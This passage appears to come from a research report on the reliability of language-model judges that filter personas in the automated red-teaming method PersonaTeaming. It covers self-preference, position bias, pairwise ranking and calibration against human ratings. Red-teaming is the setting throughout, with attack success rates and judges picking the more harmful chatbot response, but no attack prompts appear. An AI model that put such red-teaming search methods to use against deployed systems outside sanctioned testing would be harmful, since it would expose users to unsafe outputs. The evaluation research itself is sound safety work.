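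The evidence for the recognition theory has also weakened, because the 2024 experiment behind it no longer clearly shows self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reran that experiment, which used news summaries, with their stricter control. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries nearly half the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries more often, by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on the other. The samples were small (59 and 104 summaries), and another model decided which summaries were inferior.

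Rewriting a persona should reduce self-preference if judges respond to predictable wording, but if they respond to any sign of authorship, rewriting helps only if it removes those signs.

### Does the bias spoil persona filtering?

The worry about PersonaTeaming depends on four premises:

- The judge favours its own text beyond what quality justifies.
- The effect extends from answers to persona descriptions.
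- The two personas in a contest have different authors.
- The bias is large compared with the real difference between the personas.

It is plausible but unproven that GPT-4o favours its own text when it acts as the judge. Capable judges often show some self-preference in well-controlled tests, but in Yang and colleagues' test slightly more models favoured others' answers than favoured their own. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Pombal, Chae or Awuni tested GPT-4o as a judge.

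Nobody has published a test of whether self-preference extends to personas. Persona descriptions are prose with recognisable habits of phrasing, so either explanation from 2024 could apply. But Deng and colleagues have the model fill in a template with set fields, which leaves less room for style than an essay does. Chae and colleagues found no clear self-preference once they removed style completely, and a persona template falls somewhere between their lists and ordinary prose. The judge's task also differs, because it rates how well a persona suits a seed prompt rather than how good the description is.

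**The personas have different authors.** This premise usually fails. A fitness score can be written as

*s* = *q* + *b* + *e*,

where *q* is the persona's real suitability, *b* is the judge's bias towards the author and *e* is random error. If one model wrote both personas, *b* is the same for both and cancels when PersonaTeaming compares the scores. The current persona is normally an earlier winner, so once a generated persona has won a contest, every later contest is between two generated personas.

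The premise holds when a handwritten persona is compared with a generated one. This could happen in the first comparison of a run, or in every comparison if the system always starts from the same handwritten persona. It could also happen if a developer used the score to choose between a practitioner's own persona and the model's suggestion. That is easy to imagine in PersonaTeaming Playground, Deng and colleagues' interactive version, where people write their own personas. A filter that favoured the model's writing there would exclude the human perspectives that the tool is meant to include.

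Familiarity could still affect scores when the same model wrote both personas. If the seed prompt is about sourdough, a candidate written for it will be easier for the model to predict than a current persona written earlier about tax. If predictable text gets higher scores, the candidate has an advantage. Among several candidates for one prompt, the most typical would have the advantage, which would tend to reduce variety. This is an inference from studies of answers, and the effect would be hard to separate from the candidate's better match with the subject.

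**The bias matters most when two personas are almost equally suitable.** In Pombal and colleagues' medical scores, the bias was rarely more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A bias of that size wouldn't lift a tax accountant who scores 0.2 on a baking question above a baker who scores 0.9, but it could change which of two good personas scores higher. Suppose that each rating has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a generated persona gets a bonus of 0.05 over a handwritten one. If the two are equally suitable, the generated one scores higher 64% of the time instead of 50%. If the handwritten one is better by 0.05, the two are equally likely to score higher. If it is better by 0.2, the generated one scores higher 14% of the time instead of 8%.

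A judge that slightly preferred its own writing would be more likely to reject handwritten personas, and a developer could lose effective ones as a result. The historical revisionist, for example, was handwritten and had a higher ASR than generated experts.

Self-preference is therefore probably a minor problem in PersonaTeaming's published runs. The tie rule, which favours the candidate regardless of who wrote it, could easily matter more.

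### When the generator and judge follow the same instruction

A different problem is more likely to affect those runs. The generator of expert personas and the judge get nearly the same instructions, so a high score may mean only that the generator followed its instructions.

Suppose a family asks one estate agent for a house near a good school, then asks another agent whether the house is near one. If the second agent says yes, the family learns that the first agent listened, but not whether they will like living there.

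The judge has no information that the generator lacked. This is a different problem from self-preference, because a judge that favored no author could still add nothing, and a judge from another model family would probably give the same answer.

The fault affects two kinds of comparison differently. When the judge compares the candidate with a persona left over from another subject, it can easily tell which one suits the current prompt. But the system generated the candidate for that prompt, so it could choose the candidate without the judge. When the judge compares two candidates for the same prompt, both have followed the instruction, and there may be little difference to detect.

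Statisticians call this second problem restriction of range. Suppose fitness scores have a correlation *r* with attack success over all sorts of personas, good and bad. If a generator produces only personas that score well, so that the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of its original value, the correlation among those personas becomes

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²),

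assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter. With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.3, it falls to 0.17. A judge that seems useful on a mixed set of personas could therefore be nearly useless on the ones a competent generator actually writes.

Everyday-user personas are less exposed to self-preference because the judge rates them by a different standard from the one their generator follows, although the judge's standard may be wrong.

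A developer could test for this fault by generating several personas for each seed prompt, trying them all on the target, and checking whether the higher-rated ones drew more unsafe responses. The personas would all have followed the same instruction, so a correlation would show that the ratings reflected something else that affected the target's responses. If there were no correlation, the developer could give the judge information that the generator lacked, such as which earlier personas had worked on that target.

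### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from another model family. This removes any direct preference for the judge's own text, and Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that it should also remove a family preference of several points. But it may not remove all of the bias. Pombal and colleagues point out that developers often train models on similar data or on other models' outputs, so models with different names may still be related. A judge from any family might also find a model's prose more predictable than a person's. And if the new judge is worse at assessing personas, the filter could lose more accuracy than it gains.

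A panel of judges from several model families reduces the effect of any bias that only one judge has. If one of five judges adds 0.06 to the scores of personas it wrote and the others add nothing, the average rises by only 0.012. Pombal and colleagues tested majority votes by five judges. On programming tasks, the vote reduced GPT-5's self-preference ratio from 20 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On instruction-following tasks, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

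However, a panel can't average out mistakes that all its members make. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judges were wrong on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 votes.

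Pombal and colleagues found that judges from different model families also share errors. On criteria that every model's answer had failed, the judges agreed more often than chance would predict about which failures to mark as passes. Adding judges that share a mistake makes the wrong score look better supported but does not correct it.

In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, including a judge related to one of the two candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A developer comparing GPT-4o's personas with handwritten ones should therefore leave OpenAI models out of the panel. When GPT-4o wrote both personas, a panel does little about self-preference, although it may still help with other errors. Each contest takes two calls per judge.

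Rewriting both personas in one style directly reduces the differences in wording. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite pairs of answers in the same lively style before judging. Measured self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Some of the smaller model's original bias probably came from poor judgement, so the test doesn't show exactly how much self-preference the rewriting removed.

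A third model could turn each persona into short, plain statements about the person's work, knowledge and habits. This should be fairly easy, since personas already follow a template. But the model may also remove the odd details that make a handwritten persona worth using. A developer can limit this loss by showing the plain version only to the judge and giving the original to the model that rewrites the prompts.

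Changing the judge's task may help too. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in strongly biased models. Having the judge reason before its verdict is less dependable. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* reports that it reduced self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects when they applied their control, and some Qwen models became more biased. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, giving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more reasoning did not reduce self-preference.

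Statistical correction means estimating the bias and subtracting it. In the invented example with a self-preference of 0.06, a developer would subtract 0.06 from the score of every generated persona before comparing it with a handwritten one. The developer can't estimate the bias from PersonaTeaming's ordinary logs because, with one generator and one judge, a high average score could mean that the personas are good or that the judge is biased. The estimate also requires handwritten personas, and either human raters or an unrelated judge to score both groups.

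If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the developer would also need about 200 personas from each group to estimate the judge's average gap with a standard error of 0.01. The independent ratings add error of their own. Even a precise correction removes only the average bias. If the judge adds 0.12 to the most typical generated personas and nothing to unusual ones, subtracting 0.06 from all of them leaves the typical ones scored 0.06 too high and the unusual ones 0.06 too low.

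## Comparing two personas directly

PersonaTeaming scores two personas separately, then uses the scores only to choose between them. A developer could skip the scores and ask the judge model to choose directly. No published study has tested this with personas, so how well it would work can only be inferred from evidence on judges that compare answers or summaries.

### The procedure

In each call, the judge reads the seed prompt, both personas and one criterion, and names the persona that meets the criterion better. "Which persona is more suitable?" is a poor criterion because the judge has to guess what the developer means by "suitable". "Which persona's prompts would draw more wrong answers about refunds from this chatbot?" is better, provided the judge also gets some information about the chatbot.

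The developer then asks again in a fresh call, with the personas in the opposite order. A persona that wins both times wins the contest. If the verdict changes, the contest is a tie. Suppose the judge compares a retired baker with a pastry student for a question about sourdough, and both times it picks whichever persona comes first. Those picks depend on the order, so they give the developer no reason to prefer either persona.

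Presenting the two personas in both orders needs no extra calls, since PersonaTeaming already makes two scoring calls per contest. Each call is a little longer because it contains both personas.

A model that compares two personas directly will often prefer one where separate scores would tie, but the preference may not reflect a real difference. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open models pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When the models scored the answers separately, 85% to 93% of pairs tied. When they saw both answers together, they correctly declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs.

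When one answer really is better, a strong judge seems to identify it more often by comparing the answers than by scoring them separately. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on RewardBench in which GPT-4o, PersonaTeaming's judge, chose the better answer 90.5% of the time by comparison and 88.0% of the time with separate scores. Smaller models tended to do better with separate scores. The 88.0% matches GPT-4o's result with probability-weighted scores, while ordinary scores gave 84.0%, so a developer may be able to get much of the benefit of comparison by using probability-weighted scores instead.

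### How Rainbow Teaming's judge compares responses

*Rainbow Teaming*, the grid-based method that preceded RainbowPlus, relies on direct comparison. When a new prompt competes for a cell, a Llama 2 70B judge compares the target's responses to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and picks the more harmful response. The judge receives only the responses, not the prompts. The system repeats the comparison with the responses swapped and takes a majority vote, using four judge calls per round in most of the experiments.

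Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for this design. Earlier work had found that judges agree with people more often when comparing than when scoring. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better one can't score higher.

They tested the design by replacing the judge's comparisons with a score, the probability that the safety classifier Llama Guard gave to a response being unsafe. The scored version had a higher attack success rate when Llama Guard labelled the responses, but a lower one when GPT-4 did, apparently because the search had optimised for Llama Guard in particular. The scored version also rarely replaced prompts once their scores neared 1, while the version with comparisons kept finding replacements.

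This is good evidence against optimising one classifier's capped score, but weaker evidence for comparison itself, because the experiment changed both the judge model and the method. PersonaTeaming is also less exposed to such gaming, because its persona generator never receives the fitness scores and so can't learn to exploit them. Scores crowded near the top would still produce ties, however.

The judge in *Rainbow Teaming* also has an easier task, because it compares two responses that the target has already given. A persona judge has to predict which prompts each persona would lead to and how the target would respond to them.

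### Verdicts that change with the order

A judge has position bias if it tends to favour the item in a particular position. The bias is most harmful when the items are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of the hard set. Judges compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The table shows how often the two verdicts conflicted.

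| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The students worked on a sample of 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders, so their figures include ordinary disagreement between people. The paper's abstract says that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in "nearly a quarter" of difficult cases, but the detailed results support that only for Gemini.

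PersonaTeaming usually compares a new candidate with a persona left over from another subject. Such pairs probably resemble the easy set, while two candidates for the same prompt are more like the hard set. Developers would most want a comparison to break ties between candidates for the same prompt, but comparisons are least dependable for those pairs.

The layout of the prompt can affect which position wins. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length, with the article either before or after them. When the judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped with the order of the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. In a persona comparison, the seed prompt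 takes the article's place, so the persona next to it might have an advantage.

Some newer judges are much steadier. *Reliability without Validity* tested 16 judges and found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench's chatbot answers and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, overall preference for one position differed from an even split by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 for GPT-4o, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. These tests switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have changed the results.

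Qwen 3 8B also had the most repeatable verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so repeating the same question in the same order would have made it look like an excellent judge.

A model that shows little position bias on one task can show a strong bias on another. In the MT-Bench test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found 908 comparisons in which the order affected the verdict. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. A developer would therefore have to measure position bias on persona comparisons.

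### What to do with the ties

Swapping the order exposes position bias, but the developer must still decide who wins when the verdicts conflict. PersonaTeaming's current rule gives ties to the candidate. With one of the layouts that Zarei and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary both times in 35.8% of pairs and the first both times in 10.2%, leaving 54.1% with a consistent winner. Suppose it behaved the same way with personas, and the candidate and current persona were equally likely to win a consistent verdict. The candidate would then win this share of contests:

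| Method | Candidate wins |
|---|---:|
| One call, candidate always first | 37% |
| One call, candidate always second | 63% |
| Both orders, ties go to the current persona | 27% |
| Both orders, ties go to the candidate | 73% |
| Both orders, ties broken at random | 50% |

Keeping the present tie rule would thus favour the candidate even more than asking once in a biased order.

Letting the judge answer "equal" when it can't decide often makes its verdicts less consistent if nothing else changes. In the simplest version of the summary test, adding this option increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight settings, because judges often chose a winner in one order and "equal" in the other. The option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of both summaries against each criterion. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% when judges compared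 the summaries criterion by criterion.

Much of that consistency came from ties. With both changes, the judges answered "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. In a persona filter, the changes would mostly replace unreliable choices with ties. This avoids treating an unreliable choice as a real preference, but the filter would seldom pick a persona, and the written analyses would add to the cost of running it.

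Fixing the criteria in advance also improves comparisons, and takes less compute. Feng and colleagues had a judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers, which reduced conflicts between verdicts in the two orders by 16.1%. They suggest that a judge's standards otherwise vary with the answers it is given. A developer could similarly write one rubric per seed prompt before generating any personas.

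If the judge's token probabilities are available, the developer can also add up the probabilities it gives each persona in the two orders, as *TrustJudge* proposes. Suppose the judge gives the baker a 90% chance of being better when the baker comes first, and 45% when the student does. The two verdicts conflict, but the baker's total is 1.35 and the student's is 0.65, so the baker wins. This method takes the strength of each verdict into account and cancels position bias that is equally large in both orders.

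### Ranking a larger pool

PersonaTeaming compares only two personas at a time, but a developer might generate ten for one seed prompt and want to rank them. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a collection of wins and losses into a strength for each competitor. If persona *i* has strength *βᵢ* and persona *j* has strength *βⱼ*, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*βⱼ* − *βᵢ*)).

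Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose several judges compare three personas over a set of questions about bread and reach 15 verdicts on each pair:

| Pair | Result | Chance of the first winning, according to the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retired baker v. pastry student | 10–5 | 67% |
| Pastry student v. tax accountant | 10–5 | 67% |
| Retired baker v. tax accountant | 12–3 | 80% |

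Strengths of 1.39 for the baker, 0.69 for the student and 0 for the accountant fit these results almost exactly. Each gap of 0.69 doubles the odds, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the baker beats the student and 4 to 1 that the baker beats the accountant. Real results rarely fit this closely. A persona that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength unless the developer adds a correction.

The model can also include position bias, and *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians have long added such order effects to it. In the simplest version, the persona that comes first gets a bonus γ, so its chance of winning becomes 1 / (1 + exp(*βⱼ* − *βᵢ* − γ)). With γ = 0.5, the first of two equally strong personas wins 62% of the time. The developer estimates γ from the same comparisons as the strengths. This works best if each persona appears about equally often in each position.

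Rating each of *n* personas once takes *n* calls, while comparing every pair once takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For ten personas, that is 45 comparisons, or 90 if the judge compares each pair in both orders. With the same 90 calls, the judge could rate each persona nine times, and averaging those ratings would reduce their random error to a third. Averaged ratings are therefore the right baseline for testing pairwise comparison, and a fairly strong one if the judge's scores are noisy but unbiased.

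Sparse schedules leave out most of the pairs. In the bread example, the developer could skip comparing the baker with the accountant. The odds are 2 to 1 for the baker over the student and 2 to 1 for the student over the accountant, which imply 4 to 1 for the baker over the accountant. Any schedule works as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the personas, though longer chains give less precise results.

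Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested an adaptive schedule on 20 chatbots. Each newcomer is matched with opponents close to its estimated rank, as in a binary search, so adding one to a pool of 100 takes seven matches instead of about a hundred. The ranking agreed with human preferences about as well as one from a full tournament. However, each match covered a whole set of instructions, while personas written for one seed prompt could compete only on that prompt.

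Comparing every candidate with one fixed opponent takes the fewest comparisons, but the results depend heavily on which opponent is used. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 chatbots in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank across all baselines.

### Preference cycles

If a judge picks the baker over the student and the student over the accountant, but the accountant over the baker, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking can match all three. Bradley–Terry strengths don't reveal such cycles. If each of three personas beat the next by 10–5 in a circle, each would have 15 wins and 15 losses, and the model would give all three equal strengths.

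Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's pairwise preferences among three chatbots were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions in every case. Position bias explained part of this, since averaging over both orders of presentation reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies by 17% to 44% compared with random ordering. Letting it declare ties increased them.

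Cycles nearly disappear when the judge picks the same winner in both orders. In the summary experiment, at most 1.7% of triples with a consistent winner for all three pairs contained a cycle. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples met that condition, depending on the judge and layout, so position bias left most triples without a usable ranking.

Some apparent inconsistencies may also be harmless. *TrustJudge* traces most inconsistencies to ties, such as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. A judge would give these ratings if A were slightly better than B, B were slightly better than C, and it could detect only the larger difference between A and C. Using the probabilities from both orders, as in the baker and student example, reduced inconsistencies of all kinds from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B.

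Cycles aren't a problem in PersonaTeaming's current comparisons, because each one normally involves a different seed prompt. If the baker beats the accountant on a prompt about bread and loses on one about tax, the two results are consistent. Cycles matter only when a developer ranks several personas for the same prompt.

### Style, length and authorship

Seeing two items together can draw a judge's attention to differences unrelated to the criterion. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower, making it more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, but only about 9% of the time when it scored the answers separately.

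Part of that gap could arise because the separate scores were coarse. A judge that gave every answer a 5, for example, would never switch. But coarseness wasn't the only reason the scores were stable. In another test, judges had to identify which answer followed the instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced accuracy for comparisons but hardly changed it for separate scores. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which are now old, and the experiments didn't include GPT models.

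Persona descriptions can easily contain details that distract the model comparing them. It might choose a "fearless, award-winning baker" over a "retired baker" with the same knowledge and habits, even if both would lead to identical prompts. Describing both personas in the same plain style would reduce this risk.

Length may need controlling too. In the summary experiment, the longer draft won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers held all summaries to a similar length, the longer one still won 57%. A longer summary can contain more information, so not all of this was bias. *Reliability without Validity*, by contrast, found almost no correlation between the length of chatbot answers and the verdicts of any of its 21 judges. PersonaTeaming's personas follow a template, so it would be easy to give each field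 a word limit.

Comparison doesn't remove self-preference either. Zhang and colleagues had ten models judge each other's answers on Arena-Hard and converted the results into chess-style ratings. Judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% lower than the other judges' average, for GPT-4o, to 90% higher, for GLM-4-Flash. On another set of questions, the range was from 21% lower to 56% higher.

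These figures measure disagreement between judges, so GPT-4o might have underrated its own answers or the other judges might have overrated them. Zhang and colleagues propose adjusting each judge towards the consensus, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that this could also strengthen a bias that most judges share. The GPT-4o result gives some reason to doubt that the model favours its own personas in PersonaTeaming.

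### When a comparison is worth using

Direct comparison adds little in PersonaTeaming's usual contests, where separate scores are already enough to distinguish the personas. It is more promising for choosing among several good candidates for the same prompt, if the judge has information about the target and picks the same persona regardless of the order in which they are presented.

Before switching, a developer could run both methods on the same contests and test on the target only the pairs where they choose differently. The methods may disagree often. For GPT-5-Chat, Feng and colleagues found that separate scores and direct comparisons agreed on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones. The target's measured responses to the disputed pairs would show which method was right, which these agreement rates do not.

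Comparing two personas directly can't make up for a judge's inability to tell which personas work. In the railway chatbot example, a judge that chooses personas by their knowledge of refund rules will pick the ticket inspector over the grandmother every time, whichever is listed first. Its verdict will be wrong even though it is free of position bias.

A comparison also can't show that both personas are poor. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to every strength doesn't change any of the probabilities, so ten useless personas can produce the same ranking as ten excellent ones. A separate rating with a minimum score could reject them all, although PersonaTeaming sets no minimum. One could also enter "no persona" as a competitor and use a persona only if it beats that baseline. But the judge would still be predicting the result, and whether a persona beats the baseline can depend on the target,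 as it did for the stay-at-home mother.

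## Calibrating the ratings against human judgement

A developer who wants to reject poor personas, and not just pick the better of two, needs a minimum score. The developer has to know what the scores mean to choose that minimum sensibly.

### What a score of 0.7 could mean

Suppose a judge rates a retired baker persona 0.7 for a seed prompt about sourdough. Calling the judge calibrated might mean that an experienced red-teamer would also give the baker 0.7, or that personas rated 0.7 succeed at some known rate.

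PersonaTeaming's scoring prompt defines neither. It attaches no success rate to any score, and Deng and colleagues report no human ratings on the scale.

A score can be accurate as a judgement of a persona's suitability but inaccurate as a probability of success, or the reverse. In 2025, prompts from generated experts succeeded 23% of the time, so scores that worked as probabilities of success would have averaged 0.23, or 0.47 if success meant at least one unsafe response in ten mutations. Yet a red-teamer could reasonably call most of those personas at least somewhat suitable and give them 0.5 or more.

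Only measured results can settle how often personas with a given rating succeed, because a red-teamer's rating is also a prediction. If personas rated 0.7 succeed 20% of the time, trying one mutation from each of about 60 such personas would estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. The developer would need about 60 more personas for each additional score level.

A constant error in the ratings cancels out when the system only compares two personas. An error that varies only between seed prompts also cancels out, because PersonaTeaming rates both personas for the same prompt.

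If a judge consistently scores too high or too low, the number of personas that pass a fixed cut-off changes. Suppose red-teamers' scores would be roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A cut-off of 0.7 would pass 16% of personas. If the judge scored every persona 0.1 too high, the same cut-off would pass 50%, and if it scored them 0.1 too low, 2%.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

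Nobody has published a comparison of persona ratings with human ones. The most thorough study of rating errors by language models concerns student essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, submitted in August 2026, the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli treated language models as exam markers and looked for faults that educational researchers have long studied in human markers. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any scores.

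Twelve models from four providers marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They scored each essay out of 200 on each of five competencies, for a total out of 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already scored. Each model marked every essay at least three times, with almost no room to write out its reasoning. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

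The largest fault was severity, a marker's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other markers do. The table shows seven of the twelve judges on the Portuguese essays.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
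| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, although all twelve correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so someone choosing a judge by correlation alone would not notice its severity. On the English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair exaggerates the contrast, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one estimated from the human pair.

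The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from tutoring websites that don't list who marked each essay. This makes it uncertain how severe the judges are relative to human markers, but doesn't affect the differences between judges. The ranking of judges by severity also depended on the wording of the marking guide. It stayed mostly the same when the Portuguese guide was paraphrased (a rank correlation of 0.89), but not when the English one was (0.56).

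The judges' severity also varied with essay quality on three of the four English essay sets. On two sets, they were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. A third set showed the reverse, and the fourth showed neither pattern. Subtracting the same number from every score can't correct this kind of error.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in all five. Scores fell by 133 points, or 13% of the scale, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A school that switched between those two versions would have seen its pupils' scores fall even if their writing had not changed. Scores rose by 125 points between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite, and the smallest shift was 19 points, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, which Sunkavalli had not expected. During the study, one provider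 withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4.

A marker who likes an essay overall may raise its scores for grammar, argument and structure together. Researchers call this a halo effect and measure it as how much the separate scores correlate beyond what real differences in ability explain. Sunkavalli's registered comparison suggested that model judges showed at least as much halo as trained people. But when judges and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Asking for each competency in a separate call roughly halved the median effect in six cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16.

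After the registered tests, Sunkavalli tried correcting each judge with a small set of human-scored essays, called anchors. The table gives the typical error on other essays, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
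| Shift and rescale the scores | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchors reduced the error almost as much as 100 did, and the most flexible correction did worse than the simple ones because it overfitted. Sunkavalli correctly says that 30 to 100 anchors remove most of the error that calibration can remove, but about five-sixths of the total error remained. Anchors can correct a judge's overall severity but not its mistakes about particular essays.

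The effect on pass/fail decisions was much larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Subtracting the average difference cut this to 10%, but 16% then wrongly passed, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

### How far the essay results apply to personas

The audit covered essay marking, so applying its results to personas is an inference. Essay markers work from an established guide, whereas PersonaTeaming's scoring prompt has four unweighted criteria and a vague middle point. Judges therefore have at least as much room to differ in severity when rating personas as when marking essays, but the actual differences could be smaller or larger than 219 points in 1,000. The audit also did not include GPT-4o, PersonaTeaming's judge.

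If persona judges behave similarly, differences in severity and changes of model version have little effect on PersonaTeaming's present rule, because the judge rescores the current persona for each seed prompt and both scores in a comparison come from the same model. Disagreements about particular items can still affect the rule, and a constant correction would not remove them. In the Portuguese essay scores, these disagreements accounted for 14% of the variation, nearly as much as severity (17%).

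A developer who compares stored scores from different months, or adds a minimum score, would need to correct for both severity and version changes. A halo effect would be invisible in either case, because the judge combines all four criteria into one number. For example, a persona with an impressive job title might get credit for an unusual approach it doesn't have. Four separate calls, one per criterion, would make the halo effect easier to detect, at four times the cost.

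The correction would have to be estimated from ratings of personas. In the audit, changing from five separate scores to one overall score shifted some judges' severity by most of a standard deviation of the human scores, on the same essays. An adjustment estimated from essays, or with an earlier version of the scoring prompt, could easily make persona scores worse.

### Collecting human ratings

A sample of about 150 persona–prompt pairs would provide 100 for fitting a correction and 50 for testing it. The sample should cover the full range of seed prompts and scores. It should also include candidates that lost their contests, since otherwise nobody will find the good personas that the judge rejected.

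Judges' scores often cluster near the top of the scale, so a random sample may contain very few low scores. The developer can include more of them, but must then weight the results by each group's share of the collection. Suppose 800 of 1,000 personas score 0.8 or more, and red-teamers examine 50 from that group and 50 from the rest. If they find 40% of the high scorers and 10% of the others useful, the unweighted average is 25%. The weighted estimate for the whole collection is 80% × 40% + 20% × 10%, or 34%.

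The human raters should get the same criterion as the judge, without seeing its score or knowing who wrote the persona. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes a similar check, in which three people scored participants' work using the judge's marking guide. On average, the judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 higher than they did, and work produced with Claude models 0.16 higher. Applying the same correction to both groups would have left the GPT work with a small advantage. Comparing the gap between judge and human scores for generated and handwritten personas would likewise show whether a persona judge overrates the generated ones relative to the others.

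Finding the raters may be the hardest part. Deng and colleagues had great difficulty recruiting practitioners with red-teaming experience, and found their 11 participants through their own contacts. If four raters can be found, the workload is manageable, since spending a minute each on 150 personas would take them ten hours in total.

The developer should know how well the human raters agree with one another before treating the judge model's disagreement with them as an error. Comparing the model's agreement with the raters to their agreement with each other needs some care, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows with software tasks. In one task, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for changes to code. On the half of the notes that divided the raters most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while the raters'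 agreement with each other was only 0.40 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

GPT-4 had an easier target than the humans it seems to beat, because it was compared with a median, which is steadier than one person's opinion. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 could have been chance. Over all the notes, people were slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 0.78 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, and did not consistently improve on the older judges in the other tasks either. A newer judge may therefore need calibration as much as GPT-4o does.

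This method works best with at least four raters. With three, each rater is compared with the median of only two other ratings, which is hardly steadier than a single rating.

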